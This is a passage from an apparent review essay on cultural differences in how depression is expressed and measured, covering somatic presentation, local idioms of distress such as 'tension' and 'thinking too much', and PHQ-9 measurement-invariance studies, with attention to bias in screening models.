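Chinese culture may not explain the whole difference. Some of the Malaysians came from primary-care clinics, where people normally bring bodily complaints. Their psychiatrist sat with them while they filled in the form. Main complaints were also classified inconsistently. "No energy" counted as somatic in Malaysia, while "anergia", which means the same thing, counted as cognitive in Australia. But this inconsistency can't explain everything, because moving every Australian complaint from the cognitive category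 to the somatic one would raise the Australian figure only from 13% to 36%.

Some answers are also hard to make sense of. Among the Malaysians, 84% reported suicidal thoughts but only 40% reported thoughts of death, and more than 80% reported insomnia and more than 80% reported oversleeping. Patients answered in English, Malay or Chinese. Parker and colleagues had the translations checked by translating them back into English, but acknowledge that they did not test whether the items meant the same thing to both groups.

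### Three meanings of somatization

A patient who first tells a doctor about a headache may be choosing which symptoms to mention, may feel bodily discomfort more strongly because of depression, or may deny being distressed at all. Researchers have called all of these "somatization". Simon and colleagues measured them separately in a 1999 study, using data that the World Health Organization collected from primary-care patients in 1991 and 1992. Researchers screened 25,916 people at 15 centres in 14 countries and gave 5,447 of them a structured interview, and 1,146 of those interviewed met the criteria for major depression.

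| Meaning | Measure | Share of depressed patients | Did centres differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | gave only somatic symptoms as the reason for the visit | 69% | yes, from 45% to 95% |
| Amplification | had several somatic symptoms with no medical explanation | about 50% | not significantly |
| Denial | denied psychological symptoms when asked directly | 11% | not significantly |

Somatic presentation was least common in Paris, where nearly half of the depressed patients gave only physical symptoms as their reason for coming, and most common in Turkey. The woman with headaches and poor sleep would not have been unusual in any of the 14 countries. But when interviewers asked about psychological symptoms, few patients anywhere denied having them, and the balance of psychological and somatic symptoms was similar across centres.

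This is the best evidence against the idea that depression is a bodily illness in some countries and an emotional one in others. But part of the similarity comes from how the study defined its patients. The 1,146 could not include anyone who denied both low mood and loss of interest, so the 11% leaves out the people who denied the most. The study also averaged only about 76 depressed patients per centre, too few to rule out moderate differences between centres in how many denied their symptoms.

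*Somatic symptoms of distress*, another analysis of the World Health Organization's data, avoids the problem of the diagnosis by including patients whether or not they had depression. At every site, patients with more psychological distress also tended to have more somatic symptoms. The correlation was 0.42 overall (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and ranged from 0.20 to 0.58 between sites. Squaring the lowest and highest correlations shows that a simple count of bodily symptoms could account for 4% of the variation in distress at one site and 34% at another. Bodily complaints would therefore be a useful input for a screening model everywhere, but much more useful in some clinics than in others.

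### Interviews and questionnaires

In the World Health Organization's study, the same patients reported different symptoms when they explained their visit than when an interviewer went through a list. In a 2008 paper, Ryder and colleagues studied whether the method of asking affects the symptoms patients report. They compared 175 outpatients in China with 107 Canadians of European descent, using an open interview, a structured interview and a written questionnaire.

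The Chinese patients reported more somatic symptoms in both interviews, but not on the questionnaire. The difference in the open interview became much smaller when the researchers adjusted for demographic differences between the groups. Dere and colleagues point out that the Chinese patients therefore clearly emphasized somatic symptoms more only when a clinician they did not know asked them a fixed set of questions.

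The two groups differed more consistently in psychological symptoms. According to Kalibatseva and Leong, the Canadians reported more low mood, loss of pleasure, worthlessness and guilt whichever method the researchers used. Ryder and colleagues argued from this that researchers had focused too much on why Chinese patients "somatize" and too little on why Western patients "psychologize", or emphasise feelings and thoughts when describing depression. The word "somatization" implies that the psychological symptoms are the real illness and the bodily ones a substitute. Researchers could equally treat the Chinese patients as the norm and ask why the Canadians talked so much about guilt.

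Kalibatseva and Leong describe a possible explanation from the psychologist Anthony Marsella. In Western cultures that prize individual responsibility, people may experience depression as a loss of personal control and express it as helplessness. In cultures that value putting others first, losing control may matter less and helplessness may not become a symptom. This fits Parker and colleagues' results, in which the symptom with the largest gap was feeling helpless or hopeless. But this interpretation was made without measuring anyone's values, and a poor translation of that item could have produced the same gap.

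The broad contrast has exceptions even among Ryder's own patients. Dere and colleagues reanalyzed the data symptom by symptom and found that the Chinese patients volunteered depressed mood about as often as the Canadians did, which is far from the 9% in Hunan. Researchers now judge language models against the East–West pattern, and this finding is a reason for caution.

The method of asking about symptoms affects the data a screening model receives. A model that reads consultations receives what patients choose to tell a particular doctor, while a chatbot that goes through the PHQ-9 receives answers to direct questions. If the American half of a dataset comes from questionnaires and the Chinese half from interviews with strangers, the data will show a difference in somatic symptoms that might have disappeared if everyone had filled in the same form. Ryder's evidence suggests that using the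 same form everywhere would not remove the difference in psychological symptoms.

### Why patients emphasise bodily complaints

If stigma makes patients hold back psychological symptoms, they should be more open on paper than face to face. *The effects of the gender-culture interaction on self-reports of depressive symptoms* (Huang, Beshai and Yu, 2016) cites research in which people of Arab descent did report thoughts and feelings more readily on a written form. It also cites a study of South Asian immigrant women in England who knew that depression has both psychological and somatic symptoms but stressed the somatic ones because they seemed more legitimate. According to the review *Indian psychiatry*, Raguram and colleagues concluded that the stigma attached to particular symptoms influences which ones patients in India report.

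Ryder's results only partly support this explanation. The Chinese patients' extra somatic symptoms disappeared on the questionnaire, as expected if they had been adapting their answers to the interviewer. But they still reported fewer psychological symptoms on it than the Canadians did. Stigma could be the reason, since a form handed in at a psychiatric clinic isn't anonymous. The results would look the same if the Canadians were more inclined to describe themselves in emotional terms.

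Another explanation is that people in some cultures pay more attention to their bodies. If so, they should report more bodily symptoms whichever way a researcher asks, but they mostly don't. Ryder's questionnaire showed no difference, Parker's two groups reported equal amounts of general pain, and unexplained somatic symptoms were about equally common at all of Simon's centres. Chest pain in Parker's study is an exception. The Malaysians reported it when moderately depressed, whereas the Australians tended to report it only when very depressed.

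In a follow-up by Zhou and colleagues, again with Ryder's patients, the Chinese patients said that they focused on bodily symptoms more than the Canadians did when depressed, but less than the Canadians did when anxious. This is even harder to reconcile with a general habit of attending to the body, which should apply to both conditions, as should a general reluctance to admit to emotions. The cause seems fairly specific to depression.

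Access to care may also affect which symptoms patients report. If a clinic exists to treat physical illness, the obvious way to get care there is to report a physical complaint. In Hunan, a diagnosis of neurasthenia also brought patients sympathy and was useful at work. Reasons like these can change with the health system, even if beliefs about mind and body stay the same.

There is some direct evidence that the relationship between doctor and patient affects which symptoms patients report. In Simon's study, the odds that a depressed patient mentioned only bodily symptoms were 1.8 times as high at centres where patients had no regular doctor as at centres where most of them did (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). If 60% of depressed patients with a regular doctor mentioned only bodily symptoms, that ratio would mean about 73% of the others did. This difference is large but much smaller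 than the gap between Paris and Turkey, so other things must have mattered too. The study also compared 15 places rather than assigning patients to doctors at random, and the places with regular family doctors may also have had richer patients or longer appointments.

Huang and colleagues mention evidence that clinicians in Western countries may encourage patients to talk about feelings, for example by nodding when a patient brings them up. Some apparently Western features of depression might therefore reflect how clinicians there conduct interviews. A model trained on recordings of such interviews would learn the effects of the interviewing style together with the patients' symptoms.

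There is better evidence that the circumstances of the consultation explain the emphasis on bodily complaints than that people generally differ in how they sense their bodies. Of these explanations, only stigma does much to explain why psychological symptoms differ even on a questionnaire, and researchers have not yet separated its effect from that of a Western habit of emphasising those symptoms. The two would require different changes to a screening tool. More private or tactful questions might help if patients are hiding low mood, but if low mood is a smaller part of how they experience depression, better questions about mood won't help much, and the tool needs to give more weight to other symptoms.

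### Comparisons beyond East Asia and the West

Huang and colleagues tested whether the usual pattern holds in Egypt. They used the Beck Depression Inventory, a 21-item questionnaire, to compare 29 depressed Egyptians with 35 depressed Canadians. The study also included 67 people in the two countries who were not depressed. They expected the depressed Egyptians to score higher on somatic symptoms and the depressed Canadians higher on psychological ones.

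Neither prediction held for the groups as a whole. Depressed Egyptians and Canadians did not differ in somatic symptoms, and they differed in psychological symptoms only among men, with depressed Egyptian men scoring lower than depressed Canadian men. If this difference is real, a screening model that relies on psychological symptoms could miss more depressed men in Egypt than in Canada. But the researchers had not predicted a difference between the sexes, and the study included only 29 depressed Egyptians of both sexes, so the result is based on very few men.

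How Huang and colleagues chose participants may also have hidden some differences. They counted people as depressed only if they scored at least 14 on the questionnaire they then used to compare the two countries. This excluded depressed Egyptians who reported too few symptoms to reach that score, who are the people a screening tool is most likely to miss.

Most other studies outside the East–West comparison cover a single population. *Frequency and correlates of somatic symptoms in patients of depression* found that fatigue and disturbed sleep were the most common somatic complaints among depressed patients in Islamabad, that somatic symptoms were more severe in older patients, and that men and women did not differ. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that any of these patterns are distinctive to Pakistan. Fatigue and insomnia were also common among Parker's Australians,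 reported by 98% and 86% respectively. The Islamabad paper also cites Simon's range of 45% to 95% as consistent across centres, although a range that wide shows that the centres differed.

People of South Asian descent in English-speaking countries also report both emotional and physical symptoms of depression. *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups* covers 14 papers on their symptoms, of which 12 reported low mood and 8 reported pain. These counts of papers don't show how common each symptom is among patients, but they do show that researchers who ask about low mood in these communities usually find it.

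### Differences between clinicians

Clinicians also differ in what they look for, which the comparisons so far have left out. Jhilam Biswas and colleagues asked 47 psychiatrists in Boston and 52 in Bangalore to rank symptoms by how often they saw them in their patients. Healio's *Better understanding of cultural context vital component of global mental health* (2015) reports that the top four symptoms of depression were similar in both cities: tiring easily, losing interest in pleasurable activities, pessimism about the future and insomnia.

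Further down the list, however, the Boston psychiatrists relied more on pessimism and obsessive thoughts, while those in Bangalore relied more on pain in specific parts of the body. They differed about other disorders too. In diagnosing mania, the Indian psychiatrists gave more weight to anger, agitation and violent behaviour, and the Americans to distractibility and rapid, forceful speech.

The rankings could reflect differences between the patients or only differences in what the psychiatrists paid attention to. A psychiatrist who expects patients to have pain will ask about it, and hear about it, more often. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing psychiatrists in both cities the same recorded interviews. Until someone does, it remains possible that labels from the two cities differ for reasons unrelated to the patients.

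Diagnostic habits can affect the results of whole surveys. *Depression in the Planet's Largest Ethnic Group* describes a 1993 survey of 19,223 people in China that used questionnaires and clinical interviews based on a Chinese manual of mental disorders and on international categories. The researchers found only 16 people (0.08%) who had ever had a mood disorder. That figure would make depression several hundred times rarer in China than in the United States. Yet a separate analysis of 1990 data put the rate of major depression in China at 1.4%. Researchers have used Kleinman's findings to help explain the very low figures, since many people with depression may have been diagnosed with neurasthenia instead.

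Clinicians can also judge patients differently by race within a single health system. *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (2018), by Michael Gara of Rutgers University and colleagues, used the records of 1,657 patients at the university's outpatient clinics in the United States. Of these patients, 599 were Black and 1,058 were non-Latino white, according to Rutgers University's *The study suggests a bias in misdiagnosing blacks with major depression*. The researchers asked how many patients diagnosed with schizophrenia also screened positive for depression, defined as a PHQ-9 score of 15 or more.

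About 20% of the Black patients with schizophrenia showed signs of major depression, nearly six times the share among white patients, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Clinicians are supposed to rule out mood disorders before they diagnose schizophrenia. Gara thinks the gap arises because they tend to give too much weight to psychotic symptoms, such as hallucinations, in Black patients and overlook signs of depression. He adds that no studies show that Black people with schizophrenia are more likely than others with schizophrenia to also have major depression.

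The study does not prove that any particular patient was misdiagnosed, because the researchers worked from records without interviewing anyone again, and a person can have both schizophrenia and depression. Negeri and colleagues' figures suggest that a cut-off of 15 wrongly flags only about 4% of people without depression, although those figures did not come from patients with schizophrenia. False alarms at that rate could explain almost all of the rate among white patients, which works out at between 3% and 4%, but not the 20% rate among Black patients.

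In Hunan, the patients' complaints suggested something other than depression. At Rutgers, the Black patients had reported their symptoms on the PHQ-9, and their scores were in the same records as their diagnoses. A developer who used the scores rather than the diagnoses as labels would at least have counted these patients as possible cases of depression.

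## Interviews and fieldwork on how people describe depression

The PHQ-9 covers only nine symptoms. Someone whose worst complaint is a cramped stomach, or thoughts that won't stop, can't report it on the form, so a researcher who sees only the answers won't learn of it. Researchers have to ask open-ended questions to find such complaints.

*Explanatory models of depression in sub-Saharan Africa* (Mayston, Frissa and colleagues, 2020) describes a Ugandan study in which researchers asked 50 people in 10 villages to name the main problems that HIV had caused in their community. The villagers named 30 problems, eight of them psychological. Twenty people known locally for understanding mental health then described the psychological problems in more detail. The researchers identified two conditions from these descriptions, *yo'kwekyawa* ("hating oneself") and *okwekubaziga* ("pitying oneself"),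 which together include all nine DSM symptoms of depression. A checklist would have picked up the symptoms, but it would not have shown that people there divide them between two conditions.

A checklist would also have missed part of *nger yec*, a condition that people in South Sudan described to another team. It has the core DSM symptoms except excessive guilt, but people there distinguish it by stomach pain and diarrhoea. One person said sufferers sometimes tie a rope around their belly to stop the cramps.

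### Frequent symptoms that the DSM leaves out

Haroz, Ritchey and colleagues (2017) assembled the largest collection of qualitative studies on how people describe depression in *How is depression experienced around the world?* They searched 16,130 records and kept 138 studies, which covered 170 study populations and 77 nationalities or ethnic groups. Seven of the 15 features that came up most often were DSM symptoms. People rarely mentioned two other DSM symptoms, trouble concentrating and restlessness or slowing.

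Wahid, Ottman and colleagues (2022) reproduce the figures for non-Western populations in *Adolescent perspectives on depression as a disease of loneliness*:

| Feature | Frequency | DSM symptom of depression? |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood or sadness | 68% | yes |
| Fatigue or loss of energy | 63% | yes |
| Sleep problems | 63% | yes |
| Social isolation or loneliness | 52% | no |
| Appetite or weight problems | 50% | yes |
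| Crying a lot | 46% | no |
| Headaches | 45% | no |
| Suicidal thoughts | 44% | yes |
| Thinking too much | 39% | no |
| Loss of interest | 38% | yes |
| Anger | 36% | no (irritability can replace low mood in under-18s) |
| Worthlessness or guilt | 32% | yes |

Mayston and colleagues report that general pain was another common feature outside the DSM criteria. They also note that low mood, fatigue and poor sleep were the most common features in Western populations too, so the core of the condition looks much the same everywhere. Surprisingly, loss of interest came up less often than headaches, even though it is central to the diagnosis. The woman in the earlier example fits this pattern because she told the doctor about her headaches but did not mention the choir.

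The percentages are shares of studies rather than patients, so a feature that one participant mentions can count as much as one that everybody mentions. People may also have symptoms they don't mention. Many of Parker's Malaysian patients reported depressed mood on a list without having named it as their main complaint. Trouble concentrating may go unmentioned in the same way, although people in focus groups and interviews in Ghana named it among the most common symptoms of depression.

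Haroz and colleagues also acknowledge that their method was circular, because they used psychiatric terms to find studies. Studies that already call their subject depression are likely to recruit people with the textbook symptoms, which partly explains why the DSM symptoms ranked high. The frequent mentions of isolation, crying and headaches are more convincing because the search did not favour them.

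### Loneliness among young people in Nepal

Isolation was the most common feature of depression that the DSM doesn't list, and in Kathmandu it was the most common one overall. Wahid and colleagues interviewed nine young people there who had been depressed or showed signs of depression. All nine described loneliness, seven described low mood, two described fatigue and one described headaches.

"Loneliness" here covers staying silent, not meeting friends and wanting to be alone. One young man was glad to have friends but did not feel like talking to them. In everyday English this is withdrawal, and it is close to the DSM's loss of interest. A text model that looks for people who say they feel lonely could miss him, because he might instead write that he wants everyone to leave him alone.

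Only one of the six mental health specialists the team interviewed raised loneliness as an important part of adolescent depression. The others mostly discussed DSM symptoms. If a developer took training labels from notes written by specialists like these, the notes might leave out loneliness, which every one of the young people had described.

Nine people are too few to say much about the rarer symptoms. Even if they were a random sample, one mention of headaches would be compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 48%. Most already had a diagnosis, so they may have picked up some of their vocabulary from clinicians.

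Loneliness is not necessarily specific to depression in Nepal, either. The review *How Is Depression Experienced by Adolescents?* (2024), summarised by Kyriakopoulos, Metaxa and colleagues in *Clinical research updates* (2025), covers 884 young people in 16 countries. Loneliness and social withdrawal were both among its ten most cited features. A developer who compared Nepali teenagers with American adults could easily mistake an age difference for a cultural one.

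### Pain and the language of the heart

In Haroz's results for South Asia, four of the five most common features were somatic, including headaches and problems with the heart. The fifth was low mood. *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups* examined whether people of South Asian descent in English-speaking countries describe depression similarly, and found many references to the heart. In Punjabi, a "sinking heart" is a condition of both body and mind. In Urdu, a sinking heart expresses sadness and despair, and a weakening heart can describe someone who is easily frightened or overwhelmed.

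A 1996 study compared Asian and White patients at general practices in England. On a standard questionnaire about anxiety and depression, the two groups gave similar answers about their feelings and thoughts. But on a list of bodily complaints, the Asian patients, most of them of Pakistani descent, were more likely to report a weak or sinking heart, aches all over and a feeling of heat inside the body. All three resemble idioms in Urdu or Punjabi. This matters for screening because the patients may have been either reporting sensations or expressing sadness through the nearest phrase on the list.

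Researchers disagree about how literally to take such phrases. In a survey of elderly Bengali people in London, 77% reported heart symptoms such as pounding and breathlessness, which sound physical. A study of South Asian Muslims in Toronto, by contrast, interpreted their talk of sinking and dead hearts as emotional, although one participant described a hand squeezing their heart and said it was sometimes hard to breathe. A third view is that the question assumes a split between body and mind that the speakers don't make. This seems the most plausible view of "sinking heart", but it makes the phrase hard to code as either psychological or somatic.

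Evidence from Zimbabwe is similar. In a study of 109 patients at health centres and traditional healers' clinics in Harare, bodily complaints were the most common reason for coming, but only a fifth of the patients thought their illness was purely physical. Some people with depression may never go to a clinic. Mayston and colleagues quote a Ugandan villager who said that a person can go to hospital with a fever but not with troubling thoughts. Hospital records used to train a model would include few people who reasoned this way.

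### "Thinking too much"

In Harare, many patients blamed *kufungisa*, Shona for "thinking too much". *Thinking too much* (Kaiser, Haroz and colleagues, 2015) reviews 138 publications about similar phrases in many languages, including 60 publications from Africa and 41 from Southeast Asia. The thoughts were usually worries or memories that a person could not stop, often about money, marriage or a death. Carers of depressed patients in Uganda said that thinking too much left patients unable to concentrate or keep up a conversation, so some of the concentration problems missing from Haroz's count could have been reported as thinking too much.

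People use the phrase "thinking too much" in different ways. Of the publications Kaiser and colleagues reviewed, 48 described it mainly as a symptom, 38 as an illness in its own right, 27 as a cause of some other illness, and 18 as more than one of these. It also doesn't correspond exactly to depression. Researchers compared it to major depression in 36 publications, to general distress in another 36, and to a mixture of depression and anxiety disorders in 39. Most of these comparisons were based on similar descriptions rather than on diagnoses. When researchers did study people diagnosed with depression, those people often used the phrase for their illness. The phrase is therefore a reason to ask more questions, but it is a poor label by itself, and Kaiser and colleagues warn against treating it as another name for a psychiatric disorder.

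Overthinking may be more common among South Asians than among White people in the same countries. British Pakistani patients talked about it more than White British patients did, and Sri Lankan Australians explained their depression as overthinking, while Anglo-Australians did not. The South Asian review suggests that trauma among migrants might be the reason, but this is a guess based on a general link between trauma and rumination.

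### "Tension"

Wahid, Sarker and colleagues (2021), in *Tension and Other Idioms of Distress Among Slum Dwelling Young Men*, set out to study distress in a Dhaka slum using common Bangla words for sadness and worry. In the first six interviews, the men constantly used the English word "tension", so the researchers added questions about it and carried out 60 interviews.

The men distinguished normal tension from bad or excessive tension, with no sharp line between them. Normal tension could come before a football match or when a girlfriend's phone was switched off. Some men thought they needed it to get anything done. Excessive tension could include hopelessness, loss of interest and thoughts of death. One man said he felt tension when his wife left him, and he then drank poison.

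The interviewers also met a man whom a questionnaire might have missed. The 25-year-old said that he felt like dying and had once stayed at home for four months instead of working. He had scored 9 on the GHQ-12, a general questionnaire about distress, but in Bangladesh only scores above 11 suggest a disorder. The score came from an earlier survey, though, so he may have been better at the time.

Young people in Nepal also use the English word "tension", and describe depression as "deep tension". In both countries, much of the information is in the adjective.

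### Idioms in software, translation and questionnaires

A developer could apply a model like Chen and colleagues' word-count model to these phrases, translate the phrases word for word, or rely on the PHQ-9 instead. Each method would lose different information.

| Phrase | Word-count model | Literal translation | PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tension" (Bangladesh, Nepal) | at most one anxiety word, whether the speaker is nervous or suicidal | already English, so it passes for ordinary stress | no matching item, though lost sleep or thoughts of death would score |
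| "my heart is sinking" (Punjabi, Urdu) | a word for a body part, but none for sadness | could pass for a heart complaint | low mood, if the speaker means despair; no item if it is a sensation |
| "thinking too much" (many languages) | a thinking word, as in any calm discussion of a problem | sounds like a habit | the closest item is trouble concentrating, which is only one possible effect |

Adding "tension" to the model's list of depression words would not help much in Dhaka. If depressed and healthy men use the word equally often, its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so it does not change the model's estimate of whether a man is depressed. "Excessive tension" would be more informative, but a model that counts single words would count "excessive" and "tension" separately.

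Literal translation can also mislead when the words are simple. In the Dhaka interviews, *matha gorom*, "head is hot", meant anger, but an English reader might think of a fever. The meaning of *kharap*, "bad", depends on the noun it goes with. With *mon*, the heart and mind together, it means sadness. With *mejaj*, or mood, it can mean anger, and with *matha*, the head, it is an insult meaning that someone is crazy. Translating all three as "feeling bad" would make a symptom of depression indistinguishable from anger or an insult.

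Translating "depression" literally can also cause problems. Selim (2010), in *Cultural Dimensions of Depression in Bangladesh*, found that hardly anyone in two villages recognised *bishonnota*, the literal Bangla word for depression, although an earlier survey had used it. When Selim described a depressed person to the villagers, they called the condition *chinta rog*, "worry illness", and mentioned bodily symptoms first, then sadness when she asked further. One of the young men in Dhaka used a form of *bishonnota* to describe himself, so the literal translation may still work in the capital.

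Building a questionnaire from local idioms does not guarantee that it will work well. The Amritsar Depression Inventory comes from Punjab, India, and includes bodily complaints that British questionnaires omit. When researchers tried it in London, it detected depression better in White English patients than in Punjabi ones, and it was not valid for either group. Among Punjabi patients who had lived in England for more than 30 years, it did no better than chance. The GHQ-12, a British questionnaire, worked better in both groups. Idioms may lose their meaning when people move, or the inventory may be a weak questionnaire. Statistical tests of whether items work the same way across groups can help distinguish between these explanations.

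### Researchers' own categories

Researchers differ in how they classify what people tell them. Wahid's team in Dhaka treated "tension" as the central idea and fitted everything else around it. The review of South Asian minorities found the word in seven papers but left it out of its main findings because people described it as something like lasting stress, not as a symptom. Both decisions are defensible, given how widely the word's meaning varies. But a developer who took a list of symptoms from the review would leave out a word that some suicidal men use for their condition.

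Researchers' training affects how they record what people say. *Spotting teen depression*, a Mental Elf review of a study of adolescent depression in Brazil, Nepal and Nigeria, notes that most of the researchers had a clinical background and may have interpreted the interviews through diagnostic categories. Some men in Dhaka used phrases such as "my head freezes" for a general state of overload. A clinician may record this as "poor concentration", which could be correct, but someone who reads only the clinician's note can't check.

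The Dhaka team reduced this problem by keeping every phrase for distress in Bangla when they had the interviews translated into English for analysis, so that readers could see the man's original words.

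## Statistical tests of depression questionnaires across groups

Many screening models, including the word-count model from the Puget Sound clinics, are trained on questionnaire scores rather than diagnoses. According to *The WONE Index as a Multidimensional Assessment of Stress Resilience*, digital health research often uses questionnaires from the PHQ family. If people in one country have to be more depressed than people in another to score 10, the label "depressed" means something different in each country, and a model trained on those labels will reproduce the difference. Testing the model against the same labels won't reveal the problem, as with the incomplete clinic records described earlier.

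Researchers can look for this kind of error without diagnosing anyone, by comparing how answers to different items go together in each group.

### The factor model and measurement invariance

The tests start from a simple model of how people answer each item:

item score = intercept + loading × underlying depression + error

Researchers cannot observe underlying depression directly, so they infer it from the tendency of people who report one symptom to report the others too. They usually set the scale so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. If the fatigue item has an intercept of 1.0 and a loading of 0.6, people with an average level of depression have a mean fatigue score of 1.0, and people one standard deviation above that level have a mean score of 1.6. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a new baby or a week of night shifts. Because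 each PHQ item has only four possible answers, many studies apply the same logic but replace the intercept with thresholds, the points at which people move from one answer to the next.

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if the same model holds in every group. Researchers test this in steps, and at each step they require one more part of the model to be equal:

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What follows if it holds |
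|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items belong together | the form has the same basic structure |
| Metric | also the loadings | a given rise in depression raises each item by the same amount |
| Scalar, or strong | also the intercepts or thresholds | equally depressed people give the same answers on average |
| Strict | also the size of the errors | equally depressed people's answers also vary by the same amount |

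At each step, researchers check how much worse the model fits the data. One common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which has a maximum of 1. They usually accept a step if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01.

A shared cut-off needs at least scalar invariance. Otherwise, equally depressed people in two groups can have different average totals, and more of them will reach 10 in one group than in the other. Strict invariance matters too, because the cut-off is applied to each person's total. If equally depressed people in two groups have the same average total of 7, but the standard deviation is 2 in one group and 3 in the other, about 11% of the first group and 20% of the second will score 10 or more.

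### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning, or DIF, when equally depressed people from different groups answer it differently. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* (Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a Turkish and a Dutch person who are equally depressed. If fatigue is a more common way of expressing depression among Turkish people, the Turkish person will tend to score higher on the fatigue item, and therefore on the whole questionnaire.

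Suppose the fatigue item has a loading of 0.6 in both groups, but an intercept of 1.0 in group A and 1.5 in group B. People whose level of depression is one standard deviation above average would then have an average fatigue score of 1.6 in A and 2.1 in B. If their other eight items add up to 8.0 in both groups, their average totals are 9.6 and 10.1, on either side of the cut-off. A model trained on these labels would learn to flag people in B at a slightly lower level of depression.

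In that example the gap is half a point at every level of depression, which statisticians call uniform DIF. If the intercepts were equal but the loading were 0.6 in A and 0.9 in B, the gap would be zero at average depression, 0.3 points at one standard deviation above average, and 0.6 points at two standard deviations above. This is non-uniform DIF, and researchers could easily miss it in a study of mostly healthy people.

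### Evidence that the PHQ-9 is comparable

Several large studies have found that the PHQ-9 works in much the same way across countries and ethnic groups. *Factorial invariance of the Spanish version of the PHQ-9* (Caldichoury, Morales-Asencio and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 12,124 people in 15 Latin American and Caribbean countries. The questionnaire passed all the tests up to strict invariance by country, and the comparative fit index (CFI) stayed between 0.988 and 0.990.

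But the way Caldichoury and colleagues recruited participants probably helped produce their result. Universities, hospitals and professional associations sent out invitations, which people passed on through WhatsApp groups. About two-thirds of the participants were professionals or university students, and their average age was 31. The researchers acknowledge that participants' similar education and fluency in the language may have contributed to the result. They did not separately test Indigenous people, people of African descent or people with little schooling.

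The paper also reports too few degrees of freedom (a count of the independent pieces of information left to test the model) for a comparison of 15 countries. The model has 24 for each group, so the comparison of men and women correctly has 48. Fifteen countries should have 360, but the paper gives 144, the number for six groups. The paper describes the result as covering all 15 countries, but the test may have covered fewer or combined some of them.

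In *An Analysis of Measurement Invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, Sucitra, Novrianto and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,350 people online in Indonesia, Germany and the United States, which differ in language, religion and income. They found invariance at all four levels and nearly identical average scores, and concluded that the symptoms of depression are universal. The data don't support such a broad conclusion, because Indonesians who answer online surveys are probably more like Germans and Americans than other Indonesians are, and because the questionnaire covers only nine symptoms.

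Two European studies used better samples. In the first, *Reliability and cross-country equivalence of the 8-item version*, Arias de la Torre, Vilagut and colleagues (2023) used a health survey in which trained interviewers collected answers from randomly chosen people in 27 countries. Among 258,888 people, the PHQ-8 met the scalar level. In 24 of the 27 countries, the low-mood item best distinguished more depressed people from less depressed ones.

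Galenkamp and colleagues invited random samples of Amsterdam residents and analysed answers from 23,182 people of Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, Ghanaian, South-Asian Surinamese and African Surinamese origin. The PHQ-9 met strict invariance for both men and women. It also worked the same way in Dutch as in Turkish or English, and whether people answered online, on paper or with an interviewer's help. This is the best evidence that a single form can serve different ethnic groups in one city. Its main weakness is that only 28% of the people invited took part. Galenkamp and colleagues note that those who didn't may have included the people with the poorest mental health, those who spoke the least Dutch and those who had adapted least to Dutch life. Any differences in how the form works would probably be found among these people.

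The American evidence comes from smaller or more specialised samples. Shaff, Kahn and Wilcox (2024), in *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, studied 1,012 English-speaking adults with more than one racial or ethnic background. They found no difference in measurement between those who were partly White and those who were not, but this is weak evidence about people who identify with a single group. Reich, Rief and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural validation of the German and Turkish versions of the PHQ-9*, summarise two studies in which the English form was comparable for Black and White primary-care patients. In a third study, of people with HIV, the items on sleep, energy and slowed or restless movement worked differently for Black and White patients. Outside the United States, *Depressive symptomatology in Brazil* reports strict invariance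 by skin colour and by region.

### Items that work differently

*Are comparisons of mental disorders between Chinese and German students possible?* (Zhou, Xu and Rief, 2020) compared 413 students in Zhengzhou with 416 in Marburg and did not find full invariance. The Chinese students were more likely to report loss of interest and slowed or restless movement than equally depressed German students, while the German students were more likely to report poor sleep and fatigue. This is almost the opposite of what the stereotype of Chinese somatization predicts.

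The researchers could still compare average depression in the two groups, but only by relying on the five items that worked the same way in both: low mood, appetite, worthlessness, concentration and thoughts of death. This comparison found no significant difference. The ordinary total of all nine items, which a developer might use, does not include this adjustment.

The same students also filled in the PHQ-15, a list of 15 bodily symptoms. Even after the researchers allowed six items to have different intercepts, the model did not fit well enough to compare the groups' averages. The German students were more likely to report headaches and back pain, and the Chinese students were more likely to report a pounding heart and shortness of breath. Adding bodily symptoms to a screening form may pick up patients like the woman with headaches whom the PHQ-9 misses, but the total score could be harder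 to compare between countries.

Some of these differences may come from the questionnaire itself. The sleep item asks about trouble sleeping and sleeping too much in one question. Reich and colleagues found that it worked differently in German and Turkish, and they cite studies that found the same between English and Chinese, Spanish and French, and between German and Russian. They suspect the wording of the PHQ-9 rather than a cultural difference in sleep, because sleep items on other depression questionnaires had not shown the problem. The movement item also combines two opposites. Galenkamp and colleagues split it into two questions after people in Amsterdam found it very hard to answer in a tryout. An earlier Dutch study that kept the original wording found that the item worked differently for Surinamese and Dutch men.

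Items can also work differently between groups within one country. In a national survey of 5,347 South Koreans, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire-9 depression scale*, found only partial invariance by sex, marital status and education. The sleep item differed between men and women, and the item on thoughts of death was more closely tied to depression at some levels of education than at others. If two countries' samples differ in their proportions of men and women or in education, that could explain some of the apparent national difference.

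### Why a biased item may barely change the total

Reich and colleagues compared 1,670 Germans with 307 Turkish immigrants in Germany, of whom 191 had filled in the German form and 116 the Turkish one. Between the two language versions, four of the nine items showed DIF: loss of interest, sleep, energy and appetite. Judged only by the items without DIF, the people who used the Turkish form were 1.03 standard deviations more depressed than the immigrants who used the German form. Judged by all nine items, they were 1.04 standard deviations more depressed. (The gap itself is no surprise, because 57% of the people who used the Turkish form were psychiatric inpatients.)

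Four of the nine items were faulty, but correcting for them changed almost nothing. One reason is that a statistical test can detect a difference that is too small to matter. Another is that no single item can add more than 3 points to the total. Biases can also cancel out, for example if people in one group score a little too high on sleep and a little too low on appetite.

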